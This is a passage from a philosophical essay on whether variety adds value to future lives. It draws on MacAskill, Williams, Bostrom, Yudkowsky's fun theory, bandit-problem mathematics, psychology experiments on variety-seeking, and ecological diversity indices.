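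The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made a similar argument. He held that a world without consciousness, and specifically without pleasure, would have no value, and concluded that pleasure is the only good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore replied that pleasure might be necessary for a whole to have any value without being the source of all its value. Once people are happy, love or the awareness of beauty could make the whole better, even if these would be worthless without happiness. Variety could likewise be very valuable among happy minds even if it has no value among shuffled cards. Moore's reply shows that this position is consistent, but gives no positive reason to believe it.

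The civilisation could instead add a mind that travels through Varied Lives and delights in how different the lives are. That would satisfy the sceptic, but it would justify only as much variety as the traveller could take in. A hedonist would add that a convincing simulation of a varied universe would please the traveller just as much and use far fewer resources.

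## Variety within a single life

When isolated minds have different experiences, it is unclear who benefits from the difference. Within a single life this problem disappears, because one person has all the experiences. In a draft for Forethought, MacAskill therefore asks us to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time and choosing how to spend it. We could relive the best possible moment endlessly, or we could live through a wide range of wonderful moments, most of them slightly less good than the best. MacAskill stipulates that the repeated moment never becomes boring, and thinks most of us would still clearly choose the range.

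Suppose the best moment has welfare 10 and the others average 9. Over a million moments, the repetitive life contains 10 million units of welfare and the varied life 9 million. Someone who thinks the varied life would be better for them must deny that a life's welfare is the sum of its moments' welfare. In the two-stage formula for organic unities, they must set A(life), the value of how the moments combine, at more than a million.

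MacAskill then argues that if variety matters within a life, it matters at least somewhat across lives. Some critics doubt that people want variety for its own sake, and others doubt that what someone wants for their own life is a guide to what makes a world good.

### Williams on endless life

Most philosophers who write about very long lives assume that the people living them can still get bored. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. She lives for more than three hundred years without growing old, until everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has happened. She finds life joyless, refuses another dose and dies.

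Williams explained her condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that they will go on living. For example, someone who would rather die may still want painkillers while they are alive. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a symphony, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that someone with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires. A change of character might supply new ones, but then it is unclear why the original person should look forward to satisfying them.

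The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are self-exhausting, like the satisfaction of climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, but others are repeatable, like those of food, music and sex. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved cool water after drinking it for sixty-two years. They also doubt that projects would run out. They think Williams and his supporters seem to imagine a library with a fixed number of books, although people keep writing new novels and new diseases keep appearing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that a person might forget having satisfied a desire and so be able to pursue it again.

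According to a summary on the website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks that repeatable pleasures need suitable spacing over time. But this spacing requires only a limited number of pleasures. If each one lasts an hour and is fresh again every thirty days, 720 are enough to fill every hour forever. A mind that never tires, and so enjoys its millionth sip of water as much as its first even without a break, needs only one pleasure. Fischer's reply to Williams therefore gives no reason to vary the life of such a mind.

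### Being bored and leading a boring life

Williams anticipated the suggestion that someone might not get bored. He remarked that not being bored can be a sign that a person isn't noticing or reflecting enough. On this view boredom, like fear, can be correct or incorrect, and removing the feeling does not remove what it responds to.

Bostrom develops this idea in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about how people might live once technology has solved their practical problems. Chace, a writer on AI, explains in a review that utopians who could edit their own minds could abolish boredom but not boringness. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his brain to exult in carving furniture legs. He has finished more than a hundred thousand and is delighted with each new one. Bostrom thinks Peer's life is profoundly boring although Peer is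 never bored. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the worry is that such feelings would be objectively wrong. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Bostrom calls removing boredom "technically doable" but thinks it would have an ethical drawback, because it would take our attitudes further from how they ought to be.

A simple model illustrates the disagreement. Let V be the range of things a person can do, and suppose that the person's mood equals the rate at which V is growing plus a constant, c. When V stops growing, mood equals c. For humans, c seems to be negative, because stagnation bores us. An engineer could make c positive, and a person whose V never grew again would then feel endless bliss. Someone who agrees with Bostrom will compare this to setting a fuel gauge so that it always reads full. A hedonist will reply that mood doesn't measure anything more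 important than itself.

The hedonist can also say that Peer's life, like Uniform Bliss, would seem tedious only to an onlooker. Those who agree with Bostrom therefore have to say what the life lacks, and an obvious candidate is learning or a worthwhile object for his enthusiasm. Egan's novel suggests that variety alone would not be enough. Peer's software replaces his passion with a new one at random intervals, so his life is varied over the centuries, but many readers find it no less hollow.

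Bostrom also suspects that if others have already had all the ideas, each further year of a long life may soon add less and less objective interest. This problem would affect a varied life as well as a repetitive one, though it would take much longer to appear in the varied life.

### Yudkowsky's theory of fun

In December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on what he called fun theory, which asks what a good life would contain if people no longer had to struggle to survive.

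- **Complex novelty.** An activity is new, to a first approximation, if it can still teach the person something that earlier insights did not cover. Nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. The faster a mind generalises, the sooner different puzzles come to seem alike, but a more intelligent mind can also understand more kinds of puzzle.
- **Rising challenge.** Life should not always become easier, for the same reason that a video game should not. Yudkowsky wants to replace tedious work with better work and not with idleness.
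- **Using one's own abilities.** Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets. Yudkowsky thinks people lose something when they depend on tools they do not understand, and that a rich civilisation could let them regain it.
- **Boredom as a value.** Yudkowsky thinks people should want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities he would most want the future to keep.

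His account of boredom permits some repetition. Nobody should tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, because everything else unavoidably depends on them. Nor should anyone tire of thinking or of changing their mind in response to evidence, because these general activities can take countless particular forms. Novelty matters for what lies between these basic conditions and general activities. Someone who plays the same level of the same video game for ever is repeating themselves, even if the colours change slightly each time.

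Fun theory keeps the pluralist's list of goods but makes the value of an experience depend partly on what came before it in a person's life. On a simple list, two hours of solving a puzzle are worth twice as much as one. According to fun theory, the second hour has little value if it is spent solving the same puzzle again. So the budget argument cannot treat moments as its units, but it can still treat whole lives as units, because an experience only has to be new to the person having it, like the child's first sight of the sea. Yudkowsky's theory therefore rules out Uniform Bliss but not Copied Lives.

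Rising challenge may also require a lot of resources. Yudkowsky worries in his essay *Continuous Improvement* that minds might need exponentially more resources to keep life improving. A mind that needed 1% more each year would need about 21,000 times its original share after a thousand years.

Some critics think the theory describes only one temperament. Many people bowl every week or play the same racing game thousands of times, and do not seem to be looking for insight. Defenders reply that such people notice small differences that outsiders miss. That is probably true of bowling, but if defenders say the same of someone watching a film for the hundredth time, almost no behavior could count as evidence against the theory.

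The emphasis on learning may also be too narrow. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that an immortal would eventually have nothing left to gain from mathematics or painting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin object that this treats the experience of art as if it were a piece of information. People keep old friends even when the friendship no longer gives them new insights. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's definition of novelty, at least if he means it to cover everything worth doing.

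What counts as repetition depends on the level of description. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys a different game every day until it learns to observe its own workings and sees the same code evaluating positions in the same way every time. He admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would have the same effect on him. He also accepts that aliens might judge repetition differently. Some might be content to play the best level of the best video game for ever, while others might look at one day of one human life and have no interest in the rest. If so, human boredom is a guide to how humans should live, but it is less clear why it should determine how good an alien's life is.

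### How much an efficient agent explores

Yudkowsky denies that every intelligent agent would value variety, even though an agent must try new things to discover better ones. He expects an AI that only wants paperclips to research better methods at first, then do less and less research as it makes fewer discoveries, and finally use the best known method over and over.

The mathematics of bandit problems supports him. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average pay-offs and wants the largest total. Each trial of an option that turns out to be worse costs something, but without some trials the player cannot know which it is. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower limit on this exploration. Suppose there are two options, and the results of each follow a bell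 curve with variance 1 around its average. If the averages differ by Δ, any strategy that performs well whichever option is better must, over a large number of trials n, try the worse option on average at least about

2 × ln(n) / Δ²

times, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a gap of 0.5 and a million trials, this comes to 2 × 13.8 / 0.25, or about 110.

| Trials in total | Minimum trials of the worse option | Share of all trials |
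|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 million | about 110 | 0.011% |
| 1 billion | about 166 | 0.000017% |

Making the future a thousand times longer adds only about 55 trials of an inferior option. Having more options also makes little difference if the future is long enough. With a thousand inferior options, each worse than the best by 0.5, an agent with a trillion trials would need to use about 221,000 of them on inferior options, still a negligible share. A civilisation that valued variety only as a means of discovery would therefore have a short varied period followed by a very long uniform one.

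This calculation assumes that the options never change. If the better option might change every 10,000 trials, and the agent treats each period as a new problem, the formula gives about 74 trials of the worse option per period, or 7,400 in a million. The agent then never stops exploring, although exploration takes up less than 1% of trials. Competition can require far more variety. Against a skilled opponent at rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability, for as long as the game lasts, because the opponent can exploit any pattern.

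These replies are correct, and they matter for a civilisation with rivals or an unpredictable environment. But they don't apply to a secure civilisation with spare matter and a well-tested design for a blissful mind, and they give only instrumental reasons for variety. Human boredom probably evolved for an instrumental reason too. Bostrom suggests that ancestors who sought novelty acquired more knowledge and skill. Like the other evolved desires in Yudkowsky's account, boredom has outlasted its original purpose, and a sceptic would call it an outdated habit.

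### What people choose and what they enjoy

Psychologists have found that people often choose more variety than they turn out to want. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, let students choose snacks for three class meetings. Of those who chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with 9% of those who chose one at each meeting.

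Read and Loewenstein (1995) called this pattern *Diversification Bias*. In one of their experiments, trick-or-treating children chose two chocolate bars. When they took both at one house, every child picked two different kinds. When they took one at each of two neighbouring houses, only 48% did. Both bars went into the same bag for later, so the difference is hard to explain by what the children expected to enjoy. Read and Loewenstein suggest two causes. People who choose several things together treat them as a set, which they seem to feel should be mixed. They also mentally shorten the time between treats, so they overestimate how tired they will get of the same treat.

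In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999), participants switched from favourite songs to ones they liked less, even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. Yet people remembered varied sequences more favourably. The switching was a mistake if a listening session is judged by adding up its moments, but it may not have been if the session is judged as a whole.

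People also underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, participants visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others actually did it again. The second group enjoyed the repetition more than the first group predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. In later studies, people put up with drawbacks to avoid repeating something that they would have enjoyed as much as the new alternative, or more.

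This is strong evidence against trusting forecasts of boredom. It is weaker evidence against the preference for a varied life, because MacAskill's choice fixes how enjoyable each moment will be, so there is nothing to forecast. O'Brien's explanation gives that preference some support. People enjoyed repetitions largely because they discovered things they had missed the first time, an effect that depended on how complex the material was, and a perfect repetition of one moment contains nothing new to discover.

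The Halloween experiment is more troubling for MacAskill, because it shows that a taste for variety can depend on how someone poses the choice. Choosing an entire life at once is like choosing both chocolate bars at the same time. The results therefore suggest that the strength of people's preference for a varied life depends partly on how the question is put, though they do not show that people are wrong to want one.

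### Removing boredom and memory

Another objection is that readers cannot imagine a repetitive life without boredom. Everyone has had pleasures fade, and since nobody has had one stay perfect through a million repetitions, we may add weariness when we picture such a life and then mistake our reaction to the weariness for a judgement about value. Stipulating that there is no weariness would not help, just as telling visitors that a glass floor is safe does not stop them from feeling afraid.

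This could well explain part of the reaction, but some real cases come close to the stipulation. The British musician Clive Wearing lost the ability to form lasting memories after a brain infection in 1985. When his wife returned after a few minutes away, he greeted her joyfully, as if they had been apart for years. He did not tire of these reunions, because he could not remember the previous ones. Most people who hear about Wearing don't imagine that he was bored, but still think he suffered a terrible loss. The case isn't conclusive, since he was often distressed and had lost much of his past as well as the ability to build on it, but it suggests that people can object to repetition without imagining boredom.

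A commenter in *The saturation view some responses*, a LessWrong discussion, poses MacAskill's choice without memory. The commenter imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before, and would pick the amazing one. People sometimes say they wish they could forget a film and see it for the first time again, and the commenter thinks the twentieth viewing would then be as enjoyable as the first.

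Someone who made this choice a million times, always without memory, would pick the best moment every time and end up with the life that MacAskill expects most of us to reject. The same person may prefer variety when choosing a whole life and repetition when choosing one moment at a time, just as the children took more variety when they chose both bars together.

Hedonists have some reason to trust the separate choices, because in each one the chooser can compare two experiences directly. But a person who chooses without memory cannot consider the pattern of the life, even if it matters. A composer who forgot each note after writing it, and always chose the single note that sounded loveliest, would write the same note every time. The separate choices show which moment is best, but they can show which life is best only if a life's value is just the sum of the value of its moments, which the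 two sides dispute.

### From one life to many

MacAskill supports the second step of his argument with the idea of an impartial observer, which he traces to the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare. The observer compares two outcomes by imagining living through every life in each, then asking which would be best for them. This makes the judgement impartial, because the observer would experience everyone's joys and pains. In Uniform Bliss, the observer would live through the same moment of warmth a trillion times. An observer who prefers variety within one life would presumably choose Varied Pleasures instead, even if it contained somewhat less total pleasure.

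But the answer depends on what the observer remembers. People do not remember one another's experiences, so an observer who lived as they do would begin each life with no knowledge of the others. This is like the choice without memory, in which many people will feel much less need for variety. An observer who remembers every life has a stronger preference for variety, but also has memories that nobody in the actual world has.

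Another problem is who gains from the variety. Suppose I give up a moment at level 10 for a different one at level 9 because it makes my life as a whole richer. The loss is mine, but so is the richer life. If a designer gives a stranger a life at level 9 instead of 10 to make the world more varied, the stranger is worse off, and the richer whole is the world, which is not anyone's life. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that it applies to a whole society trade-offs that are reasonable within one life, and so fails to take the separateness of persons seriously.

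Utilitarians have an answer to Rawls that MacAskill may not be able to give. A reader of the Forethought newsletter argues that traditional utilitarians count each individual's well-being as a separate good, which matters for that individual's sake whatever happens to anyone else. According to the reader, MacAskill cannot claim this, because on his theory a person's well-being matters less when others have already had well-being of the same type.

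In his follow-up to the Forethought draft, MacAskill replies to a related objection from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that a varied life also makes some temporal parts of a person worse off. The person as they are next Tuesday could complain about getting a wonderful moment instead of the best one, but the complaint would misunderstand the value of their life as a whole. If the boundaries between persons are not morally fundamental, as many utilitarians believe, then a complaint from someone who is worse off under Variety is mistaken in the same way. MacAskill also offers a "poetic" version of the thought, that morally speaking we may all be living one life, though he does not want to rely much on the metaphysics.

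If the boundaries between lives do not matter, the argument about variety can run in either direction. MacAskill borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Broome between "uniting" and "disuniting" approaches. A uniting approach treats all beings like parts of one person, so what happens in one life can affect the value of another. A disuniting approach treats the moments of one life as separately as if they belonged to different people, and leads most naturally to the total view. Both approaches treat choices within a life the same way as choices across lives. Someone who is sure that variety matters within a life can therefore conclude that it matters across lives, while someone who is sure that strangers' experiences do not affect one another's value can conclude that variety within a life does not matter either, once boredom is gone.

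The uniting approach may also imply too much, since people care about many features of a life besides variety. Many would prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same moments in a different order. If whatever matters within a life also matters across lives, a history whose generations become steadily happier is better than the same history in reverse. Some people will accept that, but it is hard to say what the corresponding preference would be for a million simultaneous lives. Another commenter in *The saturation view some responses* thinks that we judge our own lives much more holistically than we would judge worlds as a purely altruistic deity. MacAskill can allow for such differences, since he claims only that preferences within a life should have some weight across lives.

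Even if the step succeeds, variety within lives does not guarantee variety between them. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible. They might all converge on the same highly varied life, producing something close to Copied Lives without anyone planning it. If they also value variety across lives, each could prefer that different groups live differently. Variety across lives would then be what MacAskill calls a moral public good, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone.

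The repeated-moment choice resembles Uniform Bliss more than Copied Lives. An observer of Copied Lives would repeat a whole life, including its friendships, discoveries and surprises, experiencing each as if for the first time. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Friedrich Nietzsche asked how we would respond to a demon who told us we must live our present life again, innumerable times, with nothing new in it. He thought that a person who loved life enough might want nothing more. Someone who could welcome the demon's news might still refuse to relive a single moment for ever.

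The observer can also say how much variety is worth. On the invented totals for the four futures, Varied Lives contains 10% less welfare than Copied Lives and 55% less than Uniform Bliss. For one person with a very long life ahead, choosing Varied Lives over Copied Lives means giving up a tenth of their welfare to avoid reliving the same eighty years, while choosing it over Uniform Bliss means giving up more than half to avoid reliving the same moment. The second choice sacrifices more welfare but avoids more extreme repetition, so a person could reasonably accept either trade and refuse the other.

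## Whether exact copies count and how to measure variety

An impartial observer who lived through every life in Uniform Bliss would feel the same warmth a trillion times, but only if the trillion identical minds have separate experiences. If they all share one experience, that future contains no repetition and hardly any pleasure.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains that are identical atom for atom, each of which would be conscious if it existed alone. According to the view he calls Duplication, the two brains have two experiences that feel exactly alike. According to Unification, they have only one experience, with two physical bases. Whether there are two people is a separate question, since someone could hold that one person has two indistinguishable experiences at once.

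Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to what Unification would imply. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. According to Unification, the copy would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Torture would also cause no additional pain if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

Such a copy may well exist. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, and random physical processes have some tiny chance of producing any given state of a human brain. In an infinite universe, every such state would almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we do. Unification then implies that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience we could bring about already exists.

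Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers find that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1. If Duplication is true, accurate readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If Unification is true, each possible experience of reading the instrument occurs exactly once, so there are as many mistaken experiences as accurate ones.

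Bostrom also finds it odd that consciousness should depend on distant events. If Unification were true, a brain might start producing experience at 10:32 one evening, when it entered a state no other brain had been in, and stop at 10:34 because a brain in another galaxy had gone through the same states it was about to enter millions of years ago.

These arguments show that Unification is hard to accept but don't show that it is false, and Bostrom allows that a defender might find a way to block the implications. Infinite universes are also a problem for people who add up value, since a finite addition does not increase an infinite total. But those people can still say that a pinprick causes a new pain, which a believer in Unification cannot.

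Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in earlier work, and it favoured Unification. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small matching parts between them until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side without crossing the table at any particular moment, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of matter has its own experience throughout, whether we describe the brains as moving or as exchanging material.

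Duplicating a mind raises the question of when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire of a conscious computer lengthwise, sliding insulation between the halves and pulling them apart, which produces two computers running the same mind. He thinks the insulation turns one experience into two, because only then could each half respond separately to different inputs. He argues that with unreliable insulation or components, the number of experiences could be a fraction. So even if copies count in full, a civilisation could not always count them by counting machines. It might also want the thinnest wires that physics allows, at least if matter is scarcer than energy. Thinner wires would allow more copies from the same matter, but each half carries the original current in Bostrom's example, so more copies would use more energy.

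### What unification would do to a tiled future

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized Unification in "Answer to Job", a short story in which God explains himself to the biblical Job. MacAskill quotes the central line in his follow-up to the Forethought draft. God says that, on a computational theory of identity, two people who experience only bliss are one person. Creating a second perfectly happy person would therefore add nothing, but creating Job adds something good because his life is different and is worth living despite its suffering.

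MacAskill points out that God has unlimited resources, so creating Job does not prevent him from creating happier people. A civilisation with limited resources has to choose which minds to create. According to Unification, it should first create the mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, then the same mind with one detail changed, such as the shade of an object in the background. The altered mind would count in full, whereas an exact copy would add nothing.

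Very small alterations would be enough to make the copies count separately. Forty background specks, each present or absent, allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so every mind in Uniform Bliss could have its own pattern. If the specks took up 1% of the civilisation's resources, total welfare would be about 990 billion, compared with 1 for a trillion exact copies and at most 900 billion for Varied Pleasures.

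Unification, the view that exact copies of an experience count only once, gives a slight reason to favour complexity. Minds that can feel only a thousand levels of warmth have only a thousand possible experiences between them, so a civilisation that wanted more would need minds capable of more detail. But eighty details, each either present or absent, would be enough to give a trillion trillion minds different experiences.

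MacAskill tried for some time to base his own theory on Unification. He gave up because the best future would then consist of almost identical lives, which is close to what he had wanted to avoid. This happens because Unification treats lives as completely different if they differ at all. A theory of variety needs degrees of difference, so that lives differing only by a speck count as much less varied than lives that differ greatly.

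### Distances and attributes

Economists have worked on how to measure variety because conservationists with limited funds must decide which species to save. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) calculates a collection's diversity from the distances between pairs of its members. In the simplest version, each new member adds its distance from its nearest neighbour already in the collection.

Suppose a composer alone has diversity 10, a pianist is at distance 1 from the composer, and a gardener is at distance 10 from both. The pianist then adds 1 and the gardener adds 10, for a total of 21. An exact copy of the composer adds nothing because it is at distance 0.

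This rule's answer often depends on the order in which we add the members. If three minds lie on a line at positions 0, 4 and 10, adding them from left to right contributes 4 and then 6, for a total of 10. Adding the mind at 10 before the mind at 4 contributes 10 and then 4, for a total of 14. Weitzman proved that the order makes no difference only if the two largest distances among any three members are always equal, as they can be on an evolutionary tree. He also proposed a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe object in *Diversity* that it can make a new member add more to a larger collection than to a smaller one, when it should add less.

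Distances between pairs can also fail to show that a whole collection lacks some trait. In an example adapted from Nehring and Puppe, minds can be musical, sociable, bold or patient, in any combination. One mind has none of these traits, another is bold and patient, and a third is musical and bold. We can add either a mind that is sociable and bold or one that is musical and patient. Every pair of minds will differ in exactly two traits whichever we add, but if we add the second, no mind in the collection will be sociable.

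*A Theory of Diversity* (2002) proposes giving each attribute a weight and measuring a collection's diversity as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Suppose being a mammal has weight 3, while the attributes peculiar to whales, rhinos and sharks have weights 5, 5 and 8. A whale and a shark have diversity 5 + 3 + 8 = 16. A whale and a rhino have diversity 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, because being a mammal counts once even though both are mammals.

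This handles the specks well, because a trillion patterns contain only forty specks and so add at most forty small weights. But if each exact pattern counts as its own attribute, the near-copies can again add up to an enormous score.

### Similarity and abundance

Neither method takes account of how common each type is. The mathematician Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) presents a family of indices that do, which he and Christina Cobbold introduced in 2012. They give each pair of types a similarity, z, between 0 for types with nothing in common and 1 for identical types. At what they call order 2, the index is

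D = 1 / (average similarity of two individuals picked at random).

The index is 1 divided by the average similarity between two individuals picked at random, where the same individual may be picked twice. If two types are equally common and have similarity 0.9, half of all pairs match and have similarity 1, while the other half have similarity 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the index is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the two types have nothing in common, the average is 0.5 and the index is 2. The result is an effective number of types. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) explains that a score of 32.8 means a community is nearly as diverse as one with 33 equally common and completely dissimilar species.

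Adding near-copies raises this index only slightly. If every pair of types has similarity 0.9, the score never exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however many types there are.

The table compares the measures using invented numbers. Any two near-copies have a distance of 0.001 and a similarity of 0.999, and each of their forty specks is an attribute with a weight of 0.001. The unlike types are equally common. Any two of them have a distance of 10 and a similarity of 0, and each type has its own attributes with a total weight of 10. Only numbers in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

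| Measure | A trillion exact copies | A trillion near-copies | A hundred unlike types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct experiences | 1 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Distance from nearest neighbour | 10 | about 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Total weight of attributes | 10 | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Similarity index at order 2 | 1 | about 1.001 | 100 |

A civilisation that used the nearest-neighbour rule would prefer the near-copies to the hundred unlike types, because tiny distances add up. The last two measures avoid this result, but they disagree about copies. In the future described earlier, a billion different pleasures occur once each and the other 999 billion minds all feel warmth. If the pleasures have nothing in common, that future contains a billion and one types, but its index at order 2 is only about 1.002.

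Nehring and Puppe distinguish an absolute conception of diversity, as richness, from a relative one, as difference. Adding a copy never reduces absolute diversity, but adding enough copies of one thing makes a collection nearly uniform in the relative sense. Someone who regrets that a wonderful moment will never occur has an absolute concern, which a single instance can satisfy, while someone who finds endless repetition bleak has a relative one.

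On the relative conception, adding happy people can reduce variety, which is awkward for anyone who wants more happy lives. Suppose there are four completely different types of person, with a million people of each type, giving an index of 4. Adding 96 million happy people of one type lowers the index to about 1.06, although nobody loses anything. The index also ignores total numbers. Leinster and Meckes observe that burning down half of a well-mixed forest leaves its diversity unchanged. A theory of the best future must therefore combine the index with a measure of the amount of welfare. Weitzman notes in *What to preserve* that we can add the direct benefits of species to the value of their diversity. Doing so still requires an exchange rate between the two.

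Anyone using the index must also choose its order. At order 0, rare types matter as much as common ones, while higher orders give more weight to common types. Nehring and Puppe complain that, for a related family of indices, nobody has explained what the order represents or how to choose it.

Leinster and Meckes proved that, for any fixed list of types and similarities, some mixture is the most diverse at every order. Suppose a pond can contain two frog species with similarity 0.9 and a newt species unlike either. The most diverse mixture is just over a quarter of each frog and just under half newts. In other cases, the most diverse mixture leaves out some types entirely, which conflicts with plenitude. A civilisation that cared only about variety could therefore ignore the choice of order. One that also cared about welfare would often stop short of the most diverse mixture, and different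 orders can then rank the alternatives differently.

### Random static and logical depth

All these measures require a way to tell how different two experiences are. One approach might be to treat experiences as data and measure the information in them. A standard measure of information is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data.

A very short program can produce a blank image on a screen with a million pixels, each black or white. A photograph needs a longer program, although the program can exploit patterns such as edges and areas of shadow. Random static has no patterns to exploit, so the program must list nearly every pixel, which takes about a million bits. If experiences were richer the more information they contained, the richest visual experience would be of static.

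Simple comparisons between experiences also fail for static. Two screens of random static differ in about half a million pixels, so a universe full of static would seem enormously varied in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, even though a person could hardly tell the screens apart.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a better measure of structure in "Logical Depth and Physical Complexity" (1988). An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program or one almost as short. A blank screen is shallow because its program finishes quickly. Static is shallow too, because its program contains the whole picture and only has to print it. A picture of a forest that evolved over a billion simulated years may be deep, if the rules are short and nobody can compute the result without running most of the history.

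This fits the idea that a rich life contains the results of a long process, such as an education or a friendship. But logical depth measures complexity, not variety. A program can compute one deep life and then print it a trillion times, so apart from the time spent printing, Copied Lives is no deeper than one of its lives. The idea could be extended to pairs by measuring the computing time needed to turn one life into another. Turning one screen of static into another would take a long program but very little time, so the two screens would count as close.

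Depth is not a measure of value either. A century of cruelty, a century of love and the output of a long, pointless calculation could all be equally deep. Also, no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody could calculate the exact depth of every life.

### Choosing the features that count

A whale is like a rhino because both are mammals, and like a shark because both live in the ocean. The whale is more like the shark if being a mammal has weight 3 and living in the ocean has weight 4, and more like the rhino if the weights are swapped.

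We cannot avoid choosing which features matter by treating them all equally. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible way of grouping a set of distinct objects counts as a feature, and all features count equally, then every pair of objects is equally similar. Given a whale, a rhino and a shark, any two of them share two groups, one with just those two and one with all three. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

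Accounting for similarity between species can change which community ranks as more diverse. *Entropy and Diversity* compares counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If different species are treated as having nothing in common, the canopy scores about 3.7 at order 2 and the understorey about 3.2. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the scores become about 2.4 and 2.8, which makes the understorey more diverse. The canopy's score falls further because most of its butterflies belong to three species of one genus.

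Leinster regards this flexibility as an advantage, because it forces ecologists to state their assumptions. For someone who wants to explain why variety is valuable, it is more of a problem. *Entropy and Diversity* shows that choosing the similarity of two types is equivalent to choosing the diversity, d, of an equal mixture of them, since

z = 2/d − 1.

Someone who thinks that equal amounts of warmth and sweetness count as 1.5 types of pleasure must set the similarity between the two at one third for the index to give 1.5. The result then just repeats the judgement they used to set the similarity.

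Philosophers and economists have found the same difficulty in ecology. Baumgärtner (2007), in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, rejects the common view that scientists can first measure biodiversity neutrally and then ask what it is worth. Barrotta, in *What is the meaning of biodiversity?*, argues that facts and values are entangled in the concept. MacAskill openly builds a value judgement into his own theory, which assigns experiences to different types if the differences between them matter morally.

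Two people who value variety could therefore disagree about which futures have it. Varied Pleasures is nearly as uniform as Uniform Bliss if only the degree of pleasure counts, but extremely varied if the particular quality of each sensation counts as well.

A measure of variety is not circular if we choose the features it compares for reasons unrelated to variety. For example, someone might decide on such grounds that friendships matter and background specks do not, and then compare worlds using those features. But if someone adjusts the similarities until Uniform Bliss receives a low score, that score is no further evidence against it.

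A 2026 proposal for computing types of experience is meant to avoid the need to choose features in advance. It represents a life as a path through a space of numbers, which record what a mind senses, remembers and expects, and how surprised it is. Similarity is supposed to follow from the paths themselves. In the proposal's example, a prisoner in Plato's cave can see only trees and snakes. Each appears as a pair of numbers, the first for how dangerous or striking it is and the second for its height or liveliness. The prisoner expects to see whatever he remembers, and his memory moves 45% of the way towards each new sight. When he expects a tree at (0.20, 0.80) and sees one at (0.18, 0.74), his surprise is the distance between them, about 0.06. When he later sees a snake at (0.90, 0.90), his surprise is about 0.72.

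The distances depend on which two features the designer chose and how much each counts. The prisoner's first two trees, at (0.18, 0.74) and (0.22, 0.86), are about 0.13 apart, while the second tree is 0.68 from the snake. If differences in height count ten times as much, the trees are 1.20 apart and the second tree is 0.79 from the snake, which makes it more similar to the snake than to the first tree.

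The same problem arises with whole lives. The proposal compares a prisoner who stares at a wall with a scholar who happily spends his days writing in a small room. Their sensations are similar but their thoughts are very different, so whether their lives are of the same type depends on how much sensation and thought each count. The proposal also compares a slave with an ox. Both repeatedly work and sleep, so their paths have much the same shape. To distinguish them, the proposal appeals to the much wider range of lives the slave could have led, but those lives are not part of the path that the slave's experience actually took.

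## A theory on which near-copies add less and less

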